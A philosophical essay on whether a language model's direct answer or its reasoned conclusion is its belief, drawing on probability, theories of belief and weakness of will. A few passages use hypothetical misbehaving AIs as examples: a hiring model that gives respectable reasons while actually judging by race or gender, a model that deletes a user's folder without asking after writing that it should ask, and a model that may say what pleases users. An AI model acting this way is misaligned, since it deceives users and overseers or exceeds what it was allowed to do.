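# Whether a language model's direct answer or its reasoned conclusion is its belief

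## How one model comes to give two answers

A large language model is a program that continues text, and its answer to a question can depend on whether it writes out some reasoning first. The same model may answer "yes" when told to reply with one word and "no" when told to think the question through before replying. Anyone who wants to say what the model believes then has to choose between the two answers, and there are serious reasons to doubt that either is its belief.

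Which answer counts as a model's belief affects other judgments about it, such as whether it lied. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) treats lying as asserting something contrary to what one believes. By that definition, nobody can tell whether a model lied in answering "no" without settling whether it believed "yes".

### From one token to the next

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Hofweber and colleagues write the probability of the nth token, given the tokens before it, as P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁). The software around the model picks one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the computation on the longer text, using the same weights, which are the numbers set during training.

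A direct answer is one that a model gives without first writing out any reasoning. The text before it contains the question and perhaps an instruction such as "answer only". Researchers can request a direct answer, or they can force one by starting the answer themselves and cutting the model off after a few words. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) distinguish requested answers from forced ones because many models write out their working even when the instruction forbids it.

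The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is called chain of thought. It can change the answer because it becomes part of the text from which the model answers. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of a model that has learned from Wikipedia and is asked about the climate of France's capital. Pages on countries name the capital, and pages on cities describe the climate, but few pages on countries describe the capital's climate. If the model first writes that the capital of France is Paris, it can then draw on what it learned about Paris.

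They also proved a result for a simplified case. Take a row of variables in which each depends only on its neighbour, and a model whose training data showed neighbours together but never a distant pair. For a distant pair, the direct estimate of the model that best fits their training objective spreads its probability evenly over all the possible values, since the data gave it nothing else to go on. The same model can also go by way of the variable in between:

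P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) × P(B | A)

The stepwise estimate is between the even spread and the truth. If C has two possible values and the true probability of one of them is 0.9, the direct estimate is 0.5 and the stepwise estimate is between 0.5 and 0.9. So the same weights can produce two different estimates of the same probability. The stepwise estimate is more accurate here, but that depends on the data. When Prystawski and colleagues trained language models on artificial data, intermediate steps helped only where the data had this local structure.

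### The two probabilities

Write *a* for an answer and *r* for a piece of reasoning. The probability of a direct answer is

p(a | question, "answer only")

The reasoned conclusion, the answer a model reaches at the end of written reasoning, takes more work, because the model could write many different pieces of reasoning and each leaves its own probabilities for the answer. One has to add them up, giving each the weight of its own probability:

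Σ_r p(r | question, "reason first") × p(a | question, r)

The last term leaves out the instruction to reason only for brevity; the instruction is still in the text when the model answers. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) used a sum of this kind to train models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) also do so in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, and they note that the result differs from the probability of the answer without thinking. There are far too many possible texts to compute the sum in full, so experimenters run the model many times and count how often each answer appears.

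A model could satisfy every law of probability and still give "yes" a high probability in one expression and a low probability in the other. The law of total probability, which allows one to split a probability into cases and add them up, does not make the two expressions equal, because it applies to one event under one set of conditions. Here the conditions differ, since "answer only" and "reason first" are different texts. The events also differ, since the answer comes immediately in one expression and after several hundred words written by the model in the other. If the two probabilities agree, that is a result of how this particular model was trained.

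An invented example makes the sizes easier to see. Suppose that a model reads an unsigned letter, and the question is whether the writer had ever met the person who received it. In 100 direct runs the model answers "yes" 65 times. In 100 reasoned runs it answers "no" 80 times. Suppose further that the reasoning comes in two sorts. In 75 of the reasoned runs the model dwells on the stiff greeting and argues that the two had never met, and 72 of these runs end in "no". In the other 25 it dwells on what looks like a private joke and argues that they had met, and 8 of these end in "no" all the same. The sum is then

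0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80

The model can give two answers without malfunctioning because it is responding to two different texts. One includes the instruction "answer only", and the other already contains a paragraph about a stiff greeting.

The counts also depend on how the software picks tokens. If it had always picked the most likely token, all 100 direct runs would have produced "yes", and the counts would not have shown the 35 per cent chance of "no".

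For an ideally rational thinker, the link would be tighter. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) starts from a rule of Bayesian reasoning, the standard theory of how evidence should change degrees of confidence. The rule is that the confidence you expect to have later should equal your confidence now. If I know that an hour's thought will probably leave me doubting that the two had met, I should doubt it now. If we treat the frequencies in the letter example as degrees of confidence, the model breaks this rule badly, because its confidence in "yes" falls from 0.65 to an average of 0.20. The rule is a standard for how a rational thinker's answers should fit together, and it does not make a model's answers meet that standard.

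### Three arrangements

Experimenters and philosophers describe several different situations as a model giving one answer directly and another after reasoning. These situations need separate names because an argument that works for one may fail for another.

In *separate runs*, as with the letter, the two answers come from two fresh conversations, and neither contains any trace of the other. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, first with built-in reasoning off (or, for one model, at its minimum) and then with it on. Each model's weights were the same both times. The yes-or-no verdict changed in 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in 9 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B, with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in between.

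A model can also disagree with itself under a single instruction, so small differences of this kind need some care. In the letter example, two direct runs picked at random would give different answers about 45 per cent of the time, so one "yes" and one "no" prove very little. Madur took the majority of three samples for each scenario and setting, and the three samples disagreed in up to 7 scenarios out of 100. A change in 1 per cent of verdicts could easily be noise. I would put more weight on a change in 9 per cent, though three samples is still not many.

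In a *same-conversation reversal*, the model first gives its direct answer, then reasons about the question and reaches a different answer. Because the direct answer is already in the text when the reasoning starts, each piece of reasoning has weight p(r | question, "yes"), and the final answer also depends on that "yes". The model might defend what it wrote or correct it, and the 80 "no" answers don't show which it will do because they came from separate runs. Some evidence suggests that it would defend its answer. He et al. had a second model score how confident an output was at its beginning and at its end. Across forecasting questions, contested opinions and reviews of academic papers, outputs tended to move further towards the side they favoured at the start. If the same holds for the letter, a model that has just written "yes" would reach "no" in fewer than 80 runs out of 100.

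In a *reasoning–answer mismatch*, the model's reasoning supports one answer and the model then gives another in the same run. The letter example contains eleven mismatches. In three runs the model argues that the two had never met and then answers "yes", and in eight it argues that they had met and then answers "no". A mismatch need not involve a direct answer, because the model gives its final answer after the reasoning and from a text that includes it. Of the three arrangements, this one most invites comparison with akrasia, which is acting against one's own better judgment while still holding it.

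### Belief, judgment and the possible verdicts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) defines belief, roughly, as the attitude we have whenever we take something to be true. In this philosophical sense, the word doesn't imply faith or doubt. Most accounts add that beliefs guide action and are taken as given in reasoning, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes, so someone who believes it is raining will assume rain when deciding what to wear. A belief, then, is a state of taking something to be true that guides what its holder says, infers and does. Some theories also require a stored representation with the right content, while others hold that the pattern of behaviour is enough.

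A judgment is the act of settling a question at a particular moment, and it may or may not leave a lasting belief. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) gives the example of Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month and realises at once that he must take another route. On each of the next two mornings, he drives towards the bridge. Ben certainly judged that the bridge was closed, but it is much harder to say whether he believes it as he drives.

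A further question is whether a language model can have beliefs at all. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) attributed beliefs to a model, where others had described knowledge contained in it. Their criteria for belief are undemanding and include sensitivity to new information and some logical consistency, both as matters of degree. Hofweber and colleagues require more. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text work as they should whenever they predict the text well, whether or not they are true. They allow that further training for truthfulness may turn such states into beliefs.

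Even if models meet whatever standard one sets for having beliefs, there are several possible views of what a model believes when it answers "yes" directly and "no" after reasoning. Most of them correspond to views about people like Ben in Schwitzgebel's survey of what philosophers say.

- The direct answer is the belief. Hofweber and colleagues build something like this into their measure of a model's confidence, which is the probability that it assents when asked outright whether something is so, divided by the probability that it either assents or dissents. For the letter that gives 0.65 in favour of "yes".
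- The reasoned conclusion is the belief, and the direct answer is something lesser, such as a habit or a first guess. For people, Schwitzgebel calls this the pro-judgment view.
- Both are beliefs, and the model believes two things that contradict each other.
- Neither is. Perhaps models have no beliefs, or perhaps this model had no view about the letter until the question came, and then produced an answer without acquiring one.
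- The question has no single answer. Rowbottom, in *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, defends the idea that a person's confidence may change sharply with the context, in which case one would have to ask what the model believes under this or that instruction. Schwitzgebel's own view of the human cases is that the person is somewhere in between believing and not believing, so that a plain yes or no misdescribes them.

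The verdict need not be the same for all three arrangements. When the model answers "yes" and then "no" in the same conversation, this can look like an ordinary change of mind, with "yes" as the earlier belief and "no" as the later one. That description doesn't fit separate runs, where neither answer comes before the other, since one could collect them in either order or at the same moment on different machines.

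## Philosophical arguments for each answer

The model in the letter example mostly says "yes" when asked directly and mostly says "no" after reasoning. There is a serious argument for treating each answer as its belief. One argument starts from the fact that people often already have an opinion when a question comes up, and the other from the fact that people can also make up their minds on the spot.

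### The case for the direct answer

The argument has two premises and a conclusion.

1. What a thinker believes when a question arrives depends on the state it is in at that moment, and not on the state it would reach by thinking further.
2. A direct answer comes from the model's weights and the question, plus at most a short instruction, whereas a reasoned conclusion also depends on several hundred words that the model has written since.
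3. So the direct answer is the better guide to what the model believed when the question arrived.

Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) supports the point about timing. Audi distinguishes beliefs that a person already holds but isn't thinking about from a mere disposition, or readiness, to form a belief. Someone thinking about lunch still believes that her sister lives in Leeds. She may never have considered whether her office has more than forty chairs. She might agree at once if someone raised it, but she need not have believed it beforehand. Similarly, if a model has to write a paragraph about a stiff greeting before it reaches "no", it seems to have had only a disposition to believe "no" when it was asked.

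Nishi Shah and David Velleman argue in *Doxastic Deliberation* (2005) that someone who wants to find out what she already believes can ask herself the question and notice what she is inclined to say. She must not reason about it, because that could change the belief she is trying to find. A researcher takes the same precaution by asking a model for a one-word answer.

However, a direct answer need not be retrieved from memory, since a model can work something out without writing anything down. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Early in training, the network got every sum in its training data right but did badly on new ones, so it had evidently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data,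 it had learned a general method, and the memorised answers disappeared. The network gave the same direct answer to a sum from the training data at both stages, but that answer resembled a belief already held early on and a readiness to work the answer out later.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model's standing representations are in its weights and its momentary ones are in its activations, the temporary values it computes while processing a particular text. But memorised answers and general methods are both in the weights, so this does not distinguish direct answers from reasoned conclusions. Audi's distinction supports treating a direct answer as the model's belief only if the model retrieves it rather than constructing it on the spot.

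A quick answer may also be a guess, which is an answer given without taking it to be true. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, discuss the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People readily say "two", although the story is about Noah, and early or smaller language models often did the same. Someone who says "two" does not believe that Moses sailed the Ark, as she will confirm if asked who built it. Models also made mistakes on the old riddle in which a father dies in a crash and the surgeon says of the injured boy, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the mother, and models kept giving it even when the riddle said that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues attribute such errors to linking the question too quickly to an answer already learned. They use the examples to defend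 the idea that models have minds, but the examples also count against treating a quick reply as a belief.

A model can have high measured confidence and still be guessing, because the measure that Hofweber and colleagues propose leaves out every response that takes no side. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.06 to "yes", 0.04 to "no" and 0.90 to "the letter doesn't show this". Its measured confidence in "yes" is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.6, the same as if it had split all its probability 60 to 40 between the two sides. We would naturally say that this model has no view, and that it is guessing if we force it to answer in one word.

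Still, many quick answers are not guesses. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) gave Claude a puzzle about a race between four people, with exactly one tie, between exactly two of them. There are six ways to choose the pair and six ways to order the pair and the two other runners, which makes 36 possible results. Claude could answer "36" without giving its reasoning, and Cappelen and Dever count this as knowledge. They compare Claude to a speaker who puts sentences together by shortcuts that she has trained against the rules of grammar. They argue that she follows the rules even when she doesn't apply them one by one. Direct answers could likewise be shortcuts trained to match careful reasoning. This defence is weakest when the direct answer and the reasoned conclusion conflict, which is the case at issue here, because the shortcut has then failed to match the careful reasoning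 on that question.

### The case for the reasoned conclusion

Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) takes up an observation by Gareth Evans. A person asked "Do you think there will be a third world war?" thinks about armies and treaties rather than searching her mind for an existing opinion. She finds out what she believes by considering what is true. Shah and Velleman describe the same pattern in deliberation, where the question whether to believe something gives way to the question whether it is true. They say this happens because anyone who thinks of a state as a belief already accepts truth as the standard for it. Pamela Hieronymi's *Controlling Attitudes* (2006) holds that to believe something is to have settled for oneself that it is true, which is why others may ask for one's reasons.

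These accounts yield an argument for the reasoned conclusion.

1. A thinker who weighs whether something is true, and settles the matter, thereby judges it to be true or false.
2. A model that reasons about the letter weighs the stiff greeting against the private joke and settles the matter by answering "no".
3. So "no" expresses the model's judgment.

We often treat a person's reasoned conclusion as her belief, even when her first impression was different. If a juror initially thinks the defendant is guilty but reasons her way to "not guilty", we report her verdict as "not guilty".

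How developers train models may give a further reason to count the reasoned conclusion as the belief. If training for truthfulness can turn internal states into beliefs, as Hofweber and colleagues allow, it matters which answers that training covered. Suppose developers checked and rewarded only the answers a model gave after reasoning. Truth would then be the standard for the states behind those answers, while the direct answer could be a by-product that nobody had selected for truth. Hofweber and colleagues do not go this far, and much would depend on how developers trained the particular model.

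The argument assumes that the written reasoning produced the conclusion. Cappelen and Dever accept that this assumption can be false, since a model might give reasons on request that played no part in its reaching the answer. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that interviews job candidates and gives a respectable justification for each recommendation, though it actually based the recommendation on the candidate's race or gender. Such a model may well have judged that one candidate was better, but on different grounds from those it wrote down. Experiments on whether the reasoning settles the answer are needed to find out how often this happens.

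The argument also establishes a belief, and not just a judgment, only if the conclusion lasts. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a standard model starts every conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. After the letter model reasons its way to "no", it will answer "yes" in the next new conversation as often as it did before. The model would lose its conclusion after every conversation, whereas Schwitzgebel's Ben forgot about the closed bridge on two mornings.

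One reply is that, within a single run, the conclusion stays in the text and can guide everything the model writes afterwards. We could then attribute the belief to the instance, meaning the model together with the text it is working from, for as long as the conversation continues. Another reply applies to systems with a memory. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, describe characters in a simulated town called Smallville, each run by a language model with a file of observations, reflections and plans. When a character has to act, the program selects relevant sentences from the file and feeds them back to the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini regard a sentence in this file as the best candidate for a belief. If a character reasons about the letter and saves the sentence "They had never met", the conclusion outlasts the reasoning, although the belief then belongs to the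 whole system and not to the language model by itself.

### What three theories of belief imply

Philosophers disagree about what a belief is, and this affects what one should look for in the model besides the two answers.

Dispositionalists identify a belief with a pattern of dispositions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's version, in which a person believes a claim if she is inclined to do what would get her what she wants in a world where that claim and her other beliefs were true. The direct answer and the reasoned conclusion are then two small parts of a larger pattern. To test more of the pattern, someone could ask the letter model to draft a reply for the letter's recipient and see whether it opens like a note to an acquaintance or to a stranger. If people always have the model reason before it acts, its actions will tend to follow its reasoned conclusions, and a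 dispositionalist should give those more weight.

In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) adopt a behavioural test from Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes something if it consistently says so when directly asked. "Directly" presumably means "in plain words" rather than "without reasoning", so the test does not favour the direct answer. The letter model says "yes" 65 per cent of the time in one setting and "no" 80 per cent of the time in the other, so it passes the test for neither answer. A dispositionalist may then say that the model is in between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences as part of belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that on this view a system without consciousness could be at most a borderline believer. That would hold whichever answer the system gave.

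According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs that make the best sense of its behaviour as a whole. An interpreter can sometimes explain a conflict between answers by treating one as a slip. Cappelen and Dever do something like this with the puzzle of a farmer who must ferry a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river in a boat with room for only one of them at a time. When they enlarged the boat so that everything would fit, ChatGPT still gave the usual series of crossings. When they told it to read carefully and not to assume the puzzle was a familiar one, it had the farmer take everything at once. The sensible interpretation is that the model first mistook the puzzle for the one it knew, so its hasty answer is weak evidence of what it believes about the larger boat.

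In other conflicts, the interpreter has less evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to models may be that their answers change across prompts, and they suggest two possible explanations. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, in which case the letter model's "yes" and "no" could both be sincere. Or perhaps one stable agent, with a goal such as pleasing the user, does not always say what it believes. At least one of the answers would then be insincere, but this explanation doesn't help the interpreter find out which.

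Representationalists hold that belief requires an internal state that has the right content and functions as a belief, whatever the model says. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for such a state, each of which it can meet to varying degrees.

- *Accuracy*: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, the state should mostly match the truth.
- *Coherence*: it should respect logic and stay the same when someone rewords a claim without changing its meaning.
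- *Uniformity*: the same kind of state should mark truth across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- *Use*: the model should draw on the state when it produces its output, so that altering the state alters what the model does.

The letter model's change of answer doesn't clearly violate coherence. "Answer only" and "reason first" are not two wordings of one claim, and reasoning can bring in considerations that justify a change. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how beliefs should hold together over time. The standard of use is more helpful. Suppose researchers found a state that represented "they had met" and drove the direct answer. If that state changed during the reasoning, the model would seem to have revised its belief. If it stayed the same while the model wrote "no", a representationalist would have grounds for saying that the model still believed "yes".

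Finding such a state is hard. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, which seemed to pick out the claims that a model took to be true. Its accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Cappelen and Dever doubt the whole approach because they think a detectable internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine mental state. They prefer to start from the fact that ChatGPT answers questions. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic correctly knows things about it, and that whatever knows something believes it. Because this argument depends on reliability, it favours whichever kind of answer is more often right on a given subject.

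### Whether the conflict is a fault

Hofweber and colleagues point out that a model that believes both its direct answer and a conflicting reasoned conclusion is irrational only if norms of rationality apply to it. They don't apply to a toaster, for example. The paper argues that a model trained only to predict text has no obligation to be coherent, since the text it learns from is full of contradictions, but that a model also trained for truthfulness does.

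Their argument uses a result that James Joyce proved in 1998 about degrees of confidence. The Brier score measures how far a set of confidences is from the truth, counting 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. For "yes" and "no" it is

(truth of "yes" − confidence in "yes")² + (truth of "no" − confidence in "no")²

and lower is better. Take the letter model's 0.65 for "yes" from the direct runs and its 0.80 for "no" from the reasoned runs, and treat both as the confidences of one believer. They add up to 1.45 where they should add up to 1. If the two had met, the score is 0.35² + 0.80² = 0.7625, and if they had not, it is 0.65² + 0.20² = 0.4625. Now replace the pair with 0.425 and 0.575, which do add up to 1. The scores fall to about 0.661 and 0.361. The new confidences are closer to the truth whether or not the two had met, and Joyce showed that an improvement of this kind is always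 available to someone whose confidences break the laws of probability. A believer that aims at truth therefore has reason to avoid such a pair.

This result doesn't show that the letter model is incoherent, because it concerns what one believer holds at one time. Hofweber and colleagues' own measure takes confidence only from the direct question, so it would never use these two numbers together. If the reasoning changed the model's mind, the relevant norm would be about revising beliefs, and they argue that such norms do not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. Even real incoherence may not be a failure. A model that contradicts itself may be failing to meet the norm of truth, or it may have learned its contradictory training text very well, and Hofweber and colleagues see no easy way to tell which.

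### Doubts that a model believes anything

These arguments will seem irrelevant to anyone who thinks models have no beliefs, a view Murray Shanahan defends in the influential paper *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Shanahan argues that when someone asks a bare language model who first walked on the Moon, it really answers the question of which words are likely to come next, given how people write. Shanahan also argues that believing something about the world requires the ability to tell truth from falsehood by checking beliefs against the world and revising them, which a bare language model can't do. In the letter example, "answer only" and "reason first" are different texts with different likely continuations, which seems to explain both answers without any mention of belief.

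Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system succeeds. Natural selection rewards reproduction, yet it has produced people who track the truth in some domains because doing so helps them reproduce. Tracking the truth may likewise help a model predict text. Grzankowski and colleagues add that explaining a model's output by likely words need not rule out explaining it by beliefs, just as an account of someone's neurons doesn't rule out an account of her reasons. The explanation by likely words is also uninformative, since it would have fitted the letter model equally well if the answers had been reversed.

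Models change their answers when a conversation supplies new information. Goldstein and Levinstein count this as revising beliefs, even though the weights stay fixed and the change doesn't last beyond the conversation. Some systems also take in images or control a robot arm. Shanahan was writing about the bare model and allowed that the conclusion might differ for larger systems built around one.

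A sceptic can also use the conflict between the two answers as evidence against the model having beliefs. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who passes her tutor's arithmetic tests but does no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor will start to doubt that she understands arithmetic, and one might have similar doubts about a model whose answer depends on the instruction. Grzankowski and colleagues reply by distinguishing competence from performance, since someone can have an ability and fail to show it under poor conditions. A ban on written working is a poor condition for many tasks. But this defence of the model's beliefs favours the reasoned conclusion, because it treats the direct answer as a poor performance.

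Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take a milder sceptical position in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They think it is difficult to establish what current models believe, and that at worst the facts may not settle the question. They also find that a prompt sometimes appears to change what a model believes and not merely what it says. If so, telling a model to reason, or not to, could change the belief a researcher is trying to measure.

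### Three test cases

Suppose a model has never seen the multiplication 7,384 × 2,917. It first answers directly with 21,536,128, then works the problem out in writing and gets 21,539,128, which is correct. By Audi's distinction, it had no belief about the exact product beforehand, only a readiness to form one. The direct answer looks like a partly correct guess, since the opening digits and the last digit are easy to get. The model might already have believed something vaguer, such as that the product is over 20 million. The deliberative account fits this case easily because the written working settles the question. If the model usually gets such problems right in writing and wrong without it, interpretationists will treat the direct answer as a slip, and Cappelen and Dever's appeal to reliability also favours the worked answer. A representationalist would look for a state that carries the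 correct product and may find none until the working is nearly done. The sceptic can object that a pocket calculator also gets the product right, and the correct answer alone doesn't meet that objection. For anyone who grants that models have beliefs, though, the model's belief about the exact product is its reasoned conclusion, which it formed by working the problem out.

A model asked for the capital of Missouri correctly answers "Jefferson City". It then reasons that state capitals are often large and famous, and concludes that the capital is St. Louis. Cappelen and Dever mention this mix-up as an ordinary human mistake. This kind of example best supports treating the direct answer as the belief, because the model most likely retrieved something it had learned. On the deliberative account, the model has still judged that the capital is St. Louis, even though it reasoned poorly. Dispositionalists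 would ask further questions, such as where the state's legislature meets or how to drive to the governor's office. If the answers still fit Jefferson City, they would conclude that the model has kept its original belief. Interpretationists already have a reason to prefer the true answer, since Donald Davidson held that one can only make sense of a speaker by assuming that most of her beliefs are true. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of accuracy is based on the same idea. A representationalist could look for an internal state that still represents Jefferson City as the capital while the model writes "St. Louis".

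A sceptic will say that a model's direct answer is only stored information, not a belief. Hofweber and colleagues agree that storing information isn't enough for belief, since people can learn from a dictionary even though it has no knowledge. In their view, a model differs from a dictionary only if its training aimed at truth.

A woman promised her dying brother that she would burn his diaries. She then finds in them the only proof that a man, long dead, was wrongly convicted. When asked whether she may keep the diaries, a model answers "no" directly and "yes" after reasoning. The moral question is disputed, so nobody can use accuracy to choose between the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude disputed claims from their tests for this reason. They hope that researchers can find a way to identify a model's beliefs on settled facts and then use the same method on disputed matters. That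 requires uniformity, meaning that the model represents truth in the same way across subjects. They report some evidence against uniformity, which they call weak, that the internal marks of truth can differ even between closely related kinds of statement.

Coherence still provides some evidence, since one can reword the story or check the verdict against what the model says about promises elsewhere. An interpretationist or dispositionalist could also check whether the model will help the woman write to an archive. Given Audi's distinction, the model may have had no view about this case before it was asked, even if it had views about promises in general. The deliberative account seems to suit the example, since a hard moral question calls for making up one's mind. But that account explains judgment as settling what is true, so philosophers who deny that there are moral truths would have to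 explain moral judgment differently.

Another problem is where the verdict comes from. Hofweber and colleagues worry that human feedback connects a model only to what the raters believe to be true. Raters' beliefs about the capital of Missouri nearly always match the truth, but they could disagree about the diaries, and a model might learn to say whatever most of them approve of, with or without reasoning. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes about models to deeper disagreements over the nature of language and cognition. Settling the diaries case would also require a view about the nature of morality.

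## Whether the disagreement is a case of knowing better

A model that reasons to "no" and then answers "yes" resembles a person who knows she has drunk enough but pours another glass. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. The drinker still thinks she should stop, so if the model is like her, "no" would be its real judgment and "yes" a failure to act on it. Whether the model is like her depends on what akrasia requires, which philosophers have debated since Plato.

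### Socrates, Aristotle and Davidson

In Plato's *Protagoras* (translated 1924), Socrates denies that anyone ever acts against their better judgment (akrasia). He says that nobody who thinks a better course is possible, and is free to take it, will do anything else. When people say that pleasure overcame them, he thinks they acted out of ignorance, because they had measured near pleasures wrongly against distant pains.

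In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle objects that Socrates plainly contradicts the facts by denying that people act against what they know, but he also concedes a good deal to Socrates. People can have knowledge without using it, as when they are asleep or drunk. Aristotle doesn't find it strange for someone to act against knowledge they aren't using, but he thinks it would be extraordinary to act against knowledge they are using at that moment. Saying the right words doesn't prove that someone is using their knowledge. A drunk man can recite the verses of Empedocles, and Aristotle compares what akratic people say to the lines of actors on a stage.

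Modern discussion starts from Donald Davidson's "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), Davidson counts a person as akratic in doing *b* if she does *b* intentionally, believes she could do another action, *a*, instead, and judges that *a* would be better, all things considered. He was certain that such actions exist, but saw that two attractive principles seem to rule them out. The first is that if a person judges *a* better than *b*, she wants to do *a* more. The second is that if she wants to do *a* more and thinks she is free to do either, she will do *a* if she intentionally does either.

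Davidson's solution to the problem of akrasia depends on the words "all things considered". Hercule Poirot may think that all the evidence he has seen points on balance to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard is guilty. Similarly, the akratic person sees which action the considerations favor but does not commit herself to taking it. She doesn't contradict herself, but she is irrational because she violates the principle that one should do what one judges best on all the available reasons.

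Many later philosophers think Davidson left out the most striking cases. Michael Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and has drunk much of a bottle of wine. Sam keeps drinking even though he thinks, without qualification, that it would be best to stop, and not merely that the reasons favour stopping.

### The conditions

Akrasia in the full sense has five conditions.

1. *A better judgment.* The agent judges that one option is better overall. The phrase does not mean that the judgment is a good one.
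2. *A contrary act or attitude.* She intentionally does something else or, in the version that concerns belief, believes against her own assessment.
3. *Both present together.* She still holds the judgment when she acts. If she has dropped it by then, she has changed her mind.
4. *One agent.* The agent who acts is the one who made the judgment.
5. *No compulsion.* She was able to follow her judgment, which is also Socrates' proviso that she is free to do the better thing.

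An answer that contradicts the reasoning before it does not automatically meet the second condition, because akratic action goes against a judgment about what to do. Suppose a witness concludes that two people never met but tells the police that they did. If she thinks lying is the best thing to do, she is doing what she judges best. To meet the condition, the letter model would have to judge that it should answer "no" and then answer "yes". This requires a further judgment beyond concluding that "no" is correct, though the difference may be small when someone has asked for the correct answer. A clearer example would be a model with control over someone's files that writes that it would be best to ask before deleting anything, then deletes a folder without asking. The Akrasia Benchmark and studies of a "knowing–doing gap" look for conflicts between models' stated judgments about what is best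 and their actions.

### Believing against one's own assessment

Akrasia can also occur in belief. Sophie Horowitz (2014) describes an agent as epistemically akratic if she believes something that she thinks her evidence does not support. Luzon, in *Epistemic Akrasia and Treacherous Propositions*, gives the example of Luna, a student who hears sceptical arguments that she cannot fault. Luna concludes that she shouldn't believe she has hands, but she still believes she has them because she keeps seeing them.

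Luna doesn't contradict herself, because she does not believe that she has no hands. A model that believed both "they had met" and "they had never met" would contradict itself, but that alone would not make it epistemically akratic. To be akratic, it would have to believe that they had met while judging that it had no adequate grounds for believing so. Reasoning that weighs the stiff greeting against the private joke and ends in "no" is about the letter, and may not include any judgment about whether the model is justified in believing "yes". A sentence such as "nothing here supports the idea that they had met" would come closer to that judgment.

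Some philosophers who accept akratic action think akratic belief is impossible. Jonathan Adler argues that a person can still want wine after deciding not to drink, but cannot go on believing something while regarding the evidence against it as decisive. If Adler is right, a "yes" that a model still gives after judging the evidence against it decisive is not a belief and would be better called a habit.

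Others accept that people sometimes believe something while thinking their evidence doesn't support it, but disagree about whether this is always irrational. Horowitz argues that it leads to absurd reasoning. Someone who believes that the two had met, while thinking that her evidence points the other way, could infer that her evidence is misleading and that she was lucky to reach the truth. Luzon thinks this only shows that believing this way has strange consequences, and offers an argument against the belief itself. The argument uses the claim "they had met, but my evidence doesn't support that". If the evidence supported the whole claim, it would support the first half, which would make the second half false. So nobody can believe the claim both truly and with good evidence. Since that is easy to work out, Luzon concludes that nobody ought to believe the claim.

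On the other side, David Christensen argues in *Epistemic Akrasia* (2022) that akratic beliefs are sometimes rational. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*, collect counterexamples, several of which depend on people's imperfect knowledge of what they believe. In one, an oracle tells you that if you believe a certain claim, you ought to believe it, and that if you don't, you ought not to. You think you believe it, so you infer that you ought to, but in fact you don't believe it. You now lack a belief you think you are required to have, which Hawthorne and colleagues also count as epistemic akrasia, yet your reasoning seems faultless. A model that describes its own states inaccurately could likewise meet the definition without being irrational, so a statement disowning a belief is not enough to show that the model is at odds with itself.

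### The three arrangements

The arrangements in which models give conflicting answers meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | Separate runs | Same-conversation reversal | Reasoning–answer mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better judgment | Only in the reasoned run | Only after the direct answer | Yes, if the model accepts its own reasoning |
| Contrary act or attitude | In the other run | Yes, but it comes first | Yes, unless the answer is a chance draw |
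| Both present together | No | Only if "yes" outlasts the reasoning | Possibly, since the reasoning is still in the text |
| One agent | Same weights, two instances | One instance | One instance |
| No compulsion | Not if researchers force the answer | Not if researchers force the answer | Usually |

Separate runs are not a case of knowing better, because no run contains both the judgment and the act against it. In every run, the weights enable the model to reach "no" if it reasons, but by Audi's distinction that may be only a disposition to believe, rather than a belief. Even if it amounted to knowledge, the model wouldn't be using it, just as Aristotle's sleeper doesn't use his, and Aristotle saw nothing strange in acting against unused knowledge.

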